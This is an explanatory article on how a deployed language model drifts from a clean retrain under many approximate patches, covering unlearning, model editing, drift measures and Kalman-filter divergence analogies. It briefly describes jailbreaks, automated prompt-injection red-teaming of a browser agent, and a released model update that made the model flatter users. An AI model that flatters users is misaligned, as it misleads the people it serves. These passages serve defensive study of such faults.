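# Drift of deployed models under many successive approximate safety patches

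## How a deployed model is patched

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to correct a model after deploying it. Retraining it from the start is slow and expensive, so they patch the deployed model instead, changing it to correct a behaviour or remove some content. Each patch is approximate, and developers apply each one to the model that the last patch produced. Over a long series, the small errors can cancel out, level off or build up. The patched model may then move away from a clean retrain, which is a model trained from the start on the corrected data and instructions, with no patches. Drift is the distance between the patched model and a stated reference, here the clean retrain.

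Suppose a company's assistant has been in service for two months. A government falls, and the company edits the model to name the new prime minister. A week later, the company patches the model again because someone has asked it to delete personal data that ended up in the training text. Then users find a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets an answer the model's safety training should have blocked, and the company gives the model a short round of training to refuse. All three patches pass their tests, and several hundred more follow over the next year. The question is then whether the model is still close to what a clean retrain would have produced, and whether anyone could tell from the tests that each patch passed.

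### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in a network affects the next. Given some text, the network uses these weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training uses a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

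The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. A training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, using far fewer examples.

Pretraining comes first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains it to do that. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good responses that people or other models have written. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its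 own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training, which trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses the same methods. Developers often mix it into instruction tuning, and OpenAI considers safety along with correctness and helpfulness when it chooses reward signals.

Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed until the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, concludes that a safety evaluation describes the model only until that update. It also points out that nothing separates the weights that carry safety training from the weights that carry everything else. The essay is about models that would learn continuously from their users, but the point also applies to separate patches. An edit to update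 a prime minister's name can, in principle, make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Edits, unlearning and corrective fine-tunes

Updating the prime minister's name calls for a model edit, a direct change to a few weight matrices that alters a chosen association. The developer supplies only a request, which *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) defines as a prompt plus the answer the model should now give. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the widely used "locate-and-edit" methods turn a request into new weights. These methods treat one matrix in the network as a lookup table that takes in a vector representing the subject of the question (the key) and returns a vector carrying the stored fact (the value). The editing program computes the key for the question about the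 prime minister and searches for a value that would make the model produce the new name. It then solves for the change to the matrix that sends the key to the new value while disturbing the output for typical other keys as little as possible. An exact formula gives this change, so the matrix itself needs no training run.

Jung and colleagues list four checks to run after a patch. The model should give the new answer to the original prompt (reliability) and to other wordings of the question (generalisation). Its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same (locality), and it should keep its general capabilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

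A deletion request calls for unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have personal data erased under certain conditions, and the survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main legal motives for unlearning research. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose influence must be removed, and usually a sample of the retain set, the rest of the training data. The goal is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced.

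The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set to raise the loss on those passages. Used alone, it can quickly do severe damage to the rest of the model. Many methods therefore minimise a sum, forgetting term + λ × retaining term, in which the second term penalises damage on the retain set and the developer chooses λ. Such a pass can change any weight in the model. The checks afterwards test whether an attacker can still extract the deleted text or infer that it was in the training data, and how much general usefulness the model has lost. Ren and colleagues found no commercial product in 2025 that openly offered unlearning, so the evidence on long runs of deletion requests came from benchmarks rather than services with real users.

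The jailbreak calls for a corrective fine-tune, a short further training run meant to fix an observed fault. The developer takes prompts that trigger the fault, along with the responses it wants or a reward for giving them, and uses ordinary training steps to change the weights. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser. An automated attacker searches for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or an email that hijack the agent. OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed, releases a new version, and continues the search.

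After fine-tuning the model, the developer tries the attack again and repeats the general tests. OpenAI says it tests ChatGPT models with automatic test sets, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial on a small number of users.

Tests of this sort can miss the combined effect of several changes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release. The parallel with patches is loose, because OpenAI describes its updates to GPT-4o as new rounds of training after pretraining, rather than as patches applied on top of earlier patches.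 But the case is still relevant to the company with several hundred patches, because that company tested only one change at a time.

### Why developers patch between versions

Cost is the most obvious reason to patch a model rather than retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for one fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3. The first figure covers data, staff and computing, and the second only a single short run, but the gap is more than ten-thousandfold, so this difference hardly matters. Edits can cost even less. Jung and colleagues edited models of seven and eight billion weights on a single graphics card.

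Speed matters as much when developers fix a safety fault. If they retrained the model from scratch to fix a jailbreak, the jailbreak would keep working through weeks or months of pretraining, and then through instruction tuning, safety training and evaluation.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that major versions are released once or twice a year. They argue that deployed models have known safety gaps between releases, much as software would without security updates. They propose placing a short trained prefix before the model's input, which leaves the weights unchanged. In 2026, only major versions fit the estimate of one or two releases a year. GPT-6 arrived in September, just over a year after the first GPT-5 models, as Hall (2026) noted in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November,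 about eleven weeks later, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Some updates come faster and keep the old name. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model for ChatGPT on 5 May, and by 4 June ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models* (2026) had reported an upgrade to it. Outsiders can't tell from a version number or release date whether the developer patched the previous weights or trained new ones.

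### Why each patch is approximate

A patch takes little compute because it uses little data. Pretraining fits billions or trillions of examples together, whereas an edit may work from one prompt and one answer. Jung and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the target answer for that one prompt gradually pushes the model away from the distribution of language it learned in pretraining. An unlearning pass uses more data, but the developer has to choose a sample of the retain set without knowing what people will later ask to delete.

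The gradient is also accurate only for small changes to the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 1, and its loss is w². The gradient is 2, so lowering w by 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.2, but the loss actually falls by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The 0.01 difference comes from the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the step. Lowering w by 0.5 should lower the loss by 1, but the loss falls by only 0.75. Training limits this error by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. A patch made in a few large steps, or in one step computed from a formula, leaves less opportunity to correct the error.

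Another limit of edits is that they change few weights, so an edit can change one fact without changing others that depend on it. Jung and colleagues edit parts of five of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, one of their two test models. After about 3,000 edits with their method, the model gave the new answer to 83% of the edited prompts but correctly answered only 18% of the questions that require an edited fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. The edits do not account for the whole gap, because chained questions are harder for any model of this size.

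### What becomes of the errors

All three kinds of patch follow the same recursion:

new weights = old weights + patch computed from the old weights + error

Here "patch" means the change a perfect method would have made, and "error" means the difference between that change and the one the real method made. The old weights appear twice, and the second appearance causes problems because the new edit is computed from weights that earlier edits may have distorted. For instance, a locate-and-edit method gets the "old value" of a fact by multiplying the key by the matrix as all previous edits have left it. If those edits have distorted the matrix, the new edit starts from a distorted value.

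To see what this does over many steps, shrink the drift to a single number D. Suppose that a share a of the old error survives each patch and that each patch adds a new error e. Then D after a patch is a × D + e, and starting from zero, after t patches:

D = e × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹)

When a = 1 the bracket is just t, so the error grows in a straight line, as e × t. If a is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at e/(1 − a). If a is above 1, each patch enlarges the errors it inherits, and the total grows exponentially. With e = 0.01:

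| Patches | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 26.1 |

After ten patches, the three cases differ so little that any measurement noise would hide the difference, but after a hundred, the largest is about 260 times the smallest. A test of a patching method that stops after a handful of patches therefore gives little evidence of how the method would behave over the several hundred patches the company applies in a year.

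The formula is greatly simplified, since real drift involves billions of weights and both a and e vary from patch to patch. It also assumes that every new error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and point in random directions, they partly cancel. For a = 1, the typical total then grows with the square root of t, reaching 0.1 after a hundred patches instead of 1. Errors from a systematic fault in the method, repeated in every patch, do not cancel in this way.

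Levelling off is not always good news either. Ren and colleagues give the illustrative example of an unlearning method that reduces the model's usefulness by 3% per request, which could add up to a loss of 45% after 20 requests. They add that the real loss per request is often much greater. In the recursion, the lost share has a = 0.97 and e = 0.03, so it levels off at 0.03/(1 − 0.97) = 1, when the model has lost all its usefulness.

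The value of *a* depends on whether anything in the patch pulls the model back towards the reference. The retaining term in unlearning can do this if it uses the original training data. Some versions of the term instead keep the model close to a snapshot taken just before the pass. If the developer takes a new snapshot for every request, the term preserves the errors from earlier passes.

Liu and colleagues found that, within one family of methods, the size of an edited matrix can either keep growing or stay bounded. Under standard locate-and-edit updates, its squared size grew by a roughly constant factor above 1 with each edit. When they rescaled every new value vector to a fixed length before writing it in, their analysis put the factor below 1, and the size stayed bounded. A matrix that grows without limit cannot stay near any fixed reference, though its size is not the same as its distance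 from a clean retrain. Because a one-line change to the method stopped the growth, the label "edit" or "unlearning" is not enough to tell which case applies. The later sections work out which case holds for which patch.

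## Comparing a patched model with a clean retrain

In the recursion for D, drift is a single number. To measure it on a real model, a developer has to choose a reference model and a way to compare the two.

### Retrain equivalence

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, compare an unlearned model with a retrained one through their predictions. They run both models on a test set of m inputs, take the difference between the two predictions for each input, square its length and average the results:

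d(patched, retrain) = (1/m) × Σ ‖patched(xᵢ) − retrain(xᵢ)‖²

The patched model is retrain-equivalent if d, the mean squared difference between the probabilities that it and the retrain give to the correct answers, is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. Suppose the patched model gives the correct answers to three questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the retrain gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, so d is about 0.017. Because d is an average, it can be small even when the patched model has a serious fault on a few questions. A difference of 0.5 on one question in a hundred, with no difference on the rest, gives the same d, 0.0025, as a difference of 0.05 on every question.

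The definition comes from unlearning, but it also applies to the other kinds of patch. For an edit that updates the name of a country's prime minister, the clean retrain is a model whose training data already named the new one.

Researchers can also compare the weights directly. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on image models, includes a measure of the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in each layer. A distance of zero means that the models are identical, but a large distance may not mean that they behave differently. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the weights change but every output stays the same. Nothing forces two training runs to put their units in the same order, so predictions are a better basis for comparing a patched model with a retrain.

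### How much two retrains differ

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples, so a second retrain with another seed gives a different model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore treat each training run as a sample from a probability distribution over models. They compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured the difference between models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

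Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they were at random initialization, and on rare tokens the runs ended further apart than they began. The rare-token result matters for deletion requests because these often concern names that appear only a few times in the training data.

These differences barely show up in average loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a 300-million-weight model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

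The usual distance between two retrains is the baseline for measuring drift. If a patched model is no further from a retrain than another retrain would be, that distance is not evidence of damage. *AI Engram* (2026) accounts for this in its scoring by comparing retrained models with retrains from other seeds, so even a perfect retrain scores below 1.0.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the floor for refusals. They took billion-weight models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then correlated those rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 means that two models have the same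 pattern of weak spots.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, trained again (one dataset only) | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the run | 0.779 |

Fixing the random seed does little to make retraining repeatable, because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to give a long run different final weights.

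For the company with several hundred patches, a clean retrain would be a new pretraining run. If its models behaved like those tested, it should expect a correlation of about 0.81 even if the patches had done no harm. Replacing the whole pretraining dataset lowered the correlation by only another 0.03, so the effect of deleting a few documents would be too small to distinguish from the noise. The noise may be lower for larger models, given what Fehlauer and colleagues found, but Chang and colleagues tested nothing above a billion weights.

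One way to get a lower floor is to keep the pretrained model and redo only the later stages. This gives the 0.984 comparison, but it doesn't work when the deleted data were in the pretraining text. The other way is to train many models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) compared the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones, but doing this with a large language model would be too expensive.

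The patched side varies too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. If a researcher uses I starting models and J unlearning runs per model, the average score has

variance = (1/I) × (variance from training + variance from unlearning / J)

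For an unlearning method called UNSIR, the average variance in forget-set accuracy was about 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs from one starting model therefore give a standard error of 6.4 points, and more runs from that model cannot reduce it below 6.2. One run from each of ten starting models reduces it to 2.5. Many published tests of unlearning use a single starting model, so their results may not carry over to another company's model, even with the same method and data.

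The comparison also needs a tolerance set in advance, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models match. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used equivalence tests, which assume that two models differ by at least the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, none of its unlearned models counted as equivalent to its baseline.

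### Three distances

For unlearning, Ren and colleagues distinguish the output distributions of the original model, the unlearned model and the ideal retrain. A series of patches adds another possible reference, the model produced by applying all the patches together to the original weights. A patched model's distances from the original, the ideal retrain and this jointly patched model are therefore easy to confuse.

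Suppose a weight starts at 1, a clean retrain would change it to 0.4, and two patches each halve it. Applying the patches one after the other leaves 0.25. If the developer instead computes both changes from the original weight, each is −0.5, and applying both leaves 0.

| Reference | Its value | Distance from the patched weight (0.25) | What the distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 0.75 | How far the patches have moved the model |
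| All patches applied together | 0 | 0.25 | The effect of patching one at a time |
| Clean retrain | 0.4 | 0.15 | How far the model is from the goal |

In this example, applying the patches together leaves the model further from the retrain than applying them in sequence. A batch-equivalent method makes sequential patching give exactly the same result as applying all the changes together, but that result may still be far from the retrain.

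A good patch has to increase the distance between the original model and the patched one. If the original is 5 units from the retrain and the patched model is within 1 unit of the retrain, then by the triangle inequality the patched model must be at least 4 units from the original. The inequality holds for any true distance, including the square root of d.

A patch can also move a model away from the original in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derived formulas for this in logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature. Suppose 110 of 1,000 training examples carry a certain feature, and the developer must delete 200 examples, ten of which carry it. The feature's share of the data rises from 11% to 12.5%, so a retrain gives it more weight. But gradient ascent on the ten deleted examples that carry it lowers the weight. With a penalty of 0.1 on large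 weights, their formulas give a weight of 0.60 in the original model and 0.65 in the retrain. Gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set gives 0.47, which is further from the retrain than the original was.

Unlearning can also move a large model further from a clean retrain. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, removed painters' styles from an image generator. To measure the distance between two models, they drew samples from each, averaged how much more probable those samples were under the model that made them than under the other, and added the two averages. For Monet, two retrains with different seeds were 0.27 apart. The original model was 84.4 from the retrain, and the models produced by four unlearning methods were between 172 and 335 from it. Two of those methods had nearly perfect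 scores on the usual test, in which a classifier no longer recognised Monet's style in at least 99% of their images.

Cho and colleagues also tested language models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Their retrains started from one shared pretrained model and left out the forget set only in fine-tuning, so the floor in this test excludes variation from pretraining. When asked about the job of an author's father, the retrains, which had never seen the answer, guessed plausible jobs. The unlearned models gave those guesses very low probabilities and instead repeated a single word, produced gibberish or said they did not know. A refusal may be good enough if the aim is only to keep the answer from users, but a retrain would not refuse, and a refusal can reveal a deletion.

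### Training order and the path-dependence theorem

The order of a model's training stages affects the result. Yu and colleagues applied the same unlearning method to two models trained on the same data in opposite order, and asked whether both could end up matching the same retrained model.

The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and the order of training affects which one the model reaches. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. Each stage penalizes movement away from the weights from the previous stage. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

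Write θ for a model's weights, X for the k forget-set inputs, y for their target answers and η for the step size. One step of ascent is

θ_new = θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Subtracting the step for one model from the step for the other cancels y, because both models use the same forget set. What remains is a rule for the gap between their weights:

gap after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × first gap, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

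Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the gap unchanged. M stretches the part of the gap that lies along the forget-set inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the first gap has some part in the stretched directions and a large enough test set detects it. The distance d between the two models therefore eventually grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

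If d between two models exceeds 4ε, at most one of them can be within ε of the retrain. Because d is a squared distance, two models that are both within ε of the retrain can be at most 4ε from each other.

In one dimension, suppose M is 0.05, so the gap grows by 5% a step. An initial gap of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3, after 100 steps. If the test input is 1 and ε is 0.01, two models that both match the retrain can differ by at most 0.2, and the gap exceeds that limit at step 62. The growth resembles the a > 1 case in the recursion for D, but here t counts the small steps within one unlearning pass rather than separate patches.

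For long runs, the theorem is less surprising than it looks. Squared loss has no upper limit, so enough steps of ascent will move almost any single model away from any fixed target, whatever its training history. Developers stop long before that, so they care about whether the order of training makes a difference within a short run.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They always kept the first three in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, which use only the forget set.

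After one pass through the forget set, the results clearly differed between orderings. Under gradient ascent, the change in mathematics accuracy varied across orderings by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-weight Llama model and 28 points for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. Both exceptions were Qwen models under SimNPO. In the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when the refusals had been in one of the first three positions, and by 0.2 when they had been last.

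Training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became unlikely in only two of the six orders.

Yu and colleagues repeated the main test with several seeds only on small models, so the differences of more than 20 points come from single runs. They also had no clean retrain to compare the models with. The models moved apart, so they can't all have matched one target closely, but the results don't show how far any of them was from that target.

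The theorem and the main experiments leave out methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during the original training, or come with a certificate. This excludes unlearning with a retaining term, which many developers would choose in practice.

### Is the retrain the wrong target?

Yu and colleagues report that when training happens in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: retrain equivalence, path independence (it works without knowing the order of training), and locality (it uses only gradients from the forget set). They conclude that retrain equivalence is an ill-posed goal for local methods and suggest that the field look for other goals.

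That conclusion is too strong for a company patching its own model. The company knows the order in which it trained the model, and usually still has the data, so it can give up path independence or locality. Someone trying to unlearn data from a downloaded model, with no record of how it was trained, has a much harder problem.

Knowing the order also makes the target unambiguous. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), a study of unlearning in models that learn tasks one after another, defines the retrain as a replay of the same sequence without the deleted tasks. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes further and uses a chronological path of retrains as its reference. Two models with different histories then have different targets, so both can succeed without contradiction.

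Even if the two models have different targets, gradient ascent still moves them away from those targets. Suppose the targets are 0.01 apart, as the two models are at the start. If the gap between the models grows by 5% per step, they are 1.3 apart after 100 steps, so their distances from their own targets must add up to at least about 1.3. Order matters so much because gradient ascent magnifies the small difference that order creates.

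When each update shrinks the difference between two models, the order of earlier updates matters less over time. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one trained model and varies the order of a fixed set of deletion requests. In its simplest case, every update multiplies the difference between two models by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. The influence of everything before the last L requests then falls in proportion to ρᴸ. With ρ = 0.9, about 0.5% of an early difference remains after 50 more requests, although the order of the most recent requests still matters.

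Two histories that converge may still converge on the same wrong model, just as D levels off above zero when a is below 1. The retrain is a hard target for a developer that knows the training order, can use retained data and has a method that shrinks errors. The target is poorly defined only when the order is unknown and different orders would produce retrains that differ by more than the seed floor.

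### Proxies when no retrain exists

A company that patches its model to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare the patched one with, so it has to rely on proxies, most of which use the original model as the reference.

The size of the weight change is the easiest proxy to compute. A developer can track the distance from the original weights or the size of each edited matrix, which repeated edits can inflate. Neither measures whether the change went in a useful direction. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), an unlearning method called SP moved the weights very far, but retraining restored the deleted knowledge more easily than it did after another method that moved the weights less.

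**Rotation of the leading singular vectors.** A weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, each pair with a number for how strongly the matrix acts along it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that the strongest directions matter most. When they kept only the directions making up the top 5% of the total strength, a Llama 3 model recovered about 63% of its original performance on general language tasks.

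They then made 2,000 edits in 20 rounds of 100, using MEMIT, a locate-and-edit method. Performance fell rapidly after round 10, but the overall similarity of the leading directions to the originals dropped sharply only after about round 15. An alarm triggered by that drop would have gone off about 500 edits too late. Individual directions rotated more gradually and were almost at right angles to the originals by round 20.

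Benchmark scores measure something users care about, but they are noisy and depend on the questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, even when the order of the data was fixed. A small drop after a patch is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much scores usually vary between training runs.

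A good score can also mislead. TOFU's "forget quality" compares the probabilities that an unlearned model and a retrain give to a fixed set of answers, with zero as the best score. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to improve a model's score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced deleted answers word for word. The test had used paraphrases of those answers, and with the original wording the score was −31.05.

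The developer can measure output divergence by comparing the next-token probabilities of the patched and original models, for instance with the KL divergence. This detects changes even when the most likely token stays the same. Rising divergence is a useful warning on prompts that no patch was meant to affect. The original model is the wrong reference for the corrected prompts, because their outputs should change.

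*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) approximates how a retrained model would treat deleted examples. Because that model would not have seen them, the method uses as its target the original model's predictions on other examples it never trained on. The original model stays fixed as the reference, so errors in later patches don't shift the target. The target is approximate because a retrained model might still learn a good deal about a deleted example from related data that remain.

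Any measure of divergence also covers only the prompts the developer chose. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare names, where a bad edit or an incomplete deletion is likely to show and where retrains also tend to differ from one another.

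## Filter divergence, covariance inflation and resets in estimation theory

A spacecraft's computer keeps an estimate of the craft's position and corrects it whenever a measurement arrives, but the true position is never available to check it against. Each correction starts from the previous estimate, so errors can carry over from one to the next. A company that patches a model without a clean retrain for comparison has a similar problem, since errors carry over from patch to patch. Engineers have studied the navigation problem since the 1960s and know a good deal about when such errors grow and how to detect and limit them.

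Their basic tool is the filter, an algorithm that updates an estimate of a hidden quantity each time a measurement arrives. Rudolf Kalman published the best-known one in 1960. NASA researchers quickly adopted it to guide the Apollo astronauts to the Moon and back, according to Aerospace America's *Rudolf Kalman's work became a mainstay in flight-control software*. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) places the filter's first publicly known use at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s.

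### The Kalman update

For a single hidden quantity x, the filter stores an estimate m and a variance P, which is the filter's own calculation of the average squared error in m. The square root of P is the standard deviation, which gives the typical size of the error. With several unknowns, P becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how the errors in different unknowns are correlated.

A measurement y equals x plus random noise with variance R. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the measurement:

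new m = (1 − K)m + Ky = m + K(y − m)

The weight K is called the gain. The difference y − m between the measurement and the filter's prediction is called the innovation.

The best gain is the one that makes the new error smallest on average. The new error is (1 − K) times the old error plus K times the measurement noise. If the two are independent, its variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0, and therefore

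K = P/(P + R)

Putting this back into the variance gives

new P = (1 − K)P

When P is much larger than R, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement, but it hardly moves when P is much smaller than R. P also shrinks at every update by an amount that doesn't depend on the measurement's value. The filter calculates P from the noise its designer assumed, so P can keep shrinking while the real error grows.

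If the quantity can change between measurements, the designer adds a variance Q to P before each update. Romberg and Davenport (2019) illustrate this in *The Kalman Filter* with three readings of a patient's pulse. If the pulse is constant, the best estimate is the average of the three. If it can drift between readings, with a variance equal to that of the measurement noise, the best estimate of the current pulse is (first + 2 × second + 5 × third)/8. For readings of 60, 64 and 68, the average is 64 and the estimate that allows for drift is 66.

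### Divergence in a running mean

Suppose a designer assumes x is constant and sets Q to zero, but x actually rises by 0.1 per step, from 0.1 at step 1 to 10 at step 100. The measurement variance is 1. The designer has no useful prior information, so P starts at infinity.

The first gain is then 1, so the estimate equals the first reading and P becomes 1. The second gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and P becomes 1/2. The third gain is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. After k readings, the gain and the variance P are both 1/k, and the estimate is the plain average of those readings.

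The true values up to step 100 average 5.05, and the current value is 10, so the mean error is 4.95. The reported variance is 1/100, so the reported standard deviation is 0.1. The mean error is about 50 times that, and the next reading will get a weight of less than 1%.

This is filter divergence. *Optimal Filtering* (Anderson and Moore, 1979) defines it as the case where the error predicted by the design equations stays bounded while the real error becomes very large relative to it, or grows without limit. The book's example is nearly the same as this one, and it notes that the filter also diverges if x takes random steps instead of rising steadily. With random steps of variance 1, the mean squared error of the running mean grows roughly as k/3, reaching about 33 after 100 steps. Under a steady rise it grows as k², which does more harm in the long run, and systematic patch errors likewise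 do more harm than random ones.

The error just after an update is, on average,

new error = (1 − K) × (old error + 0.1)

This has the same form as the recursion for D, with a = 1 − K. As the gain falls towards zero, a approaches 1 and the updates stop removing old errors. Even if x stopped rising at step 100, the estimate would still be 0.5 too low at step 1,000, with a reported standard deviation of 0.03.

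### Testing the innovations

An engineer can observe every innovation but not the estimate's error. If the filter's assumptions are right, the innovations have mean zero and variance P + R, and are uncorrelated with one another.

At step 100 of the example, the prediction is the average of the first 99 readings, which is about 5, and the true value is 10. Without noise, the innovation would be 5 and its square 25. The predicted variance of the innovation is 1/99 + 1, or about 1.01, so the squared innovation is about 25 times the predicted variance. Noise adds 1 to this ratio on average. If the filter's assumptions were right, the ratio would average 1.

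Anderson and Moore call a mismatch between the predicted and actual statistics of the innovations the prime indicator of divergence. They also list a gain that falls towards zero, but warn that this sign is less reliable. The gain should also fall when the quantity being tracked is constant.

Checking innovations one at a time is a slow way to detect the error. At step 20 the estimate is 0.95 too low, more than four reported standard deviations, but the expected innovation is only 1, no larger than the noise in a single reading. Averaging the ten innovations from steps 11 to 20 makes the error easier to detect. The expected average is about 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.33, so by step 20 it would often be large enough to raise suspicion.

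Averaging cannot reveal an error that all the measurements share. Suppose x really is constant, but the sensor always reads 1 too high. The estimate settles 1 above the truth, and since the predictions are too high by the same amount, the innovations average zero. After 100 readings the error is ten times the reported standard deviation, yet the test does not detect it. Anderson and Moore prove that zero-mean, uncorrelated innovations are enough to confirm that a filter is working optimally, but their proof assumes that the equation linking x to the measurements is known, and the faulty sensor violates that assumption.

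### What makes filters diverge

The running mean diverges because the filter's model of how x behaves is wrong, and setting Q to zero leaves no allowance for that error. Anderson and Moore think model errors cause divergence more often than computational errors do.

Savely, Cockrell and Pines (1972), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describe a problem of this kind in the Apollo programme. The command module and the lunar module each ran a filter to estimate their relative positions, and each filter treated one craft's position as perfectly known and corrected only the other's. If the supposedly known position was wrong along the direction of the orbit, the effect on the measurements resembled a constant error in the sighting angles. The lunar module's filter also estimated its radar's angle errors, and those estimates absorbed most of the mistake. The command module's filter didn't estimate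 angle errors, so the mistake went into its position estimate. In simulations for Apollo 10, the lunar module's filter often gave the better estimate, although its radar was less accurate than the command module's instruments.

Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that under certain conditions the filter's mean squared error grows without limit, and that assuming more noise in the model may or may not correct this. He used a simple one-variable system to demonstrate both "true" divergence, in which the error keeps growing, and "apparent" divergence, in which it levels off far above the value the filter calculates.

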